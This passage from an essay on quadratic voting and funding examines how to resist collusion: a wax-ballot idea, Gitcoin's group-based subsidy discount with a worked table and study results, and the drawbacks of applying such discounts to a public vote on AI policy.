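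Park and Rivest describe a ballot made of wax. Voters show identification, pay in cash and receive a block of wax, which is heavier the more votes they buy. They drop the block into the container for their side. Officials melt the wax before weighing it, which hides the individual amounts. Encryption can similarly hide the amounts in an electronic vote. But neither method stops friends or colleagues who trust one another from agreeing to buy votes, and Park and Rivest still consider quadratic voting "inherently susceptible to collusion".

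### Discounting votes from connected people

Another approach gives less weight to agreement among closely connected people. Researchers have developed it mainly for quadratic funding, which distributes subsidies to projects. Under that rule, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If four people give $1 each, the project receives $16, including a $12 subsidy, whereas a single $4 donation brings in no subsidy. One person could therefore obtain the $12 subsidy for a project by splitting $4 across four accounts. The original proposal, *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), identified collusion as perhaps the greatest challenge for quadratic funding, because organisers want both to build communities and to prevent collusion.

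*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes a version that the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin adopted. It sorts donors into groups and increases a project's subsidy only when people in different groups support it. For each pair of groups, it totals the donations from members of each group who aren't in the other, then takes the square root of the product of the two totals. The table shows the result for four donations of $1, before Gitcoin scales the subsidies to fit its budget.

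| The four donors | Subsidy |
|---|---|
| Each belongs to a different group | $12 |
| Two belong to one group and two to another | $4 |
| All belong to the same group | $0 |

*Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) treats false identities and close communities as versions of the same problem, since a false account is like a person who cares only about its creator's interests. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen argue that mathematics cannot distinguish natural cooperation from a planned attack. They found that two earlier discounting rules failed their formal test of resistance to collusion, and that a third could take a person's donation without increasing the project's funding. Their preferred rule passed several such tests. Gitcoin's first version of the new rule did not work well in practice, although it had stronger mathematical properties than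 the version Gitcoin now uses.

Gitcoin used the new rule, alone or blended with the old one, in 32 of the 38 rounds after its introduction, which distributed about $4 million. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds. Six had complained that ordinary quadratic funding favoured popular projects too much, and all eight thought the new rule distributed money better. Four worried that it gave people less reason to take part. In simulations with 25 people in five groups, the new rule produced more total value when people cared about one another's interests, even if the groups poorly matched their real connections.

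This is encouraging evidence that a discount can work on a real platform, but the study did not measure how much the projects were worth to people, and the researchers had designed the rule they were testing. A vote on AI would be harder because it has to produce one decision that both sides accept, and the losers could blame the discount. Plurality Network, a volunteer group, has applied a similar formula to quadratic votes, but only as a playful experiment that adjusts for people's workplaces and their political ideology in a video game.

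One of the volunteers pointed out that if several people independently reach the same conclusions about which projects are good, the rule treats them as a group and reduces their influence. This would matter for AI because people with a lot at stake in its speed often have something in common, such as an illness or a threatened trade. A discount would reduce the weight of 1,000 patients who met through a support group, even if each had a life at stake and they had never discussed the vote. Someone would also have to decide which connections count. Grouping voters by employer would weaken the votes of AI companies' staff, while grouping them by membership of campaign organisations would weaken those of activists.
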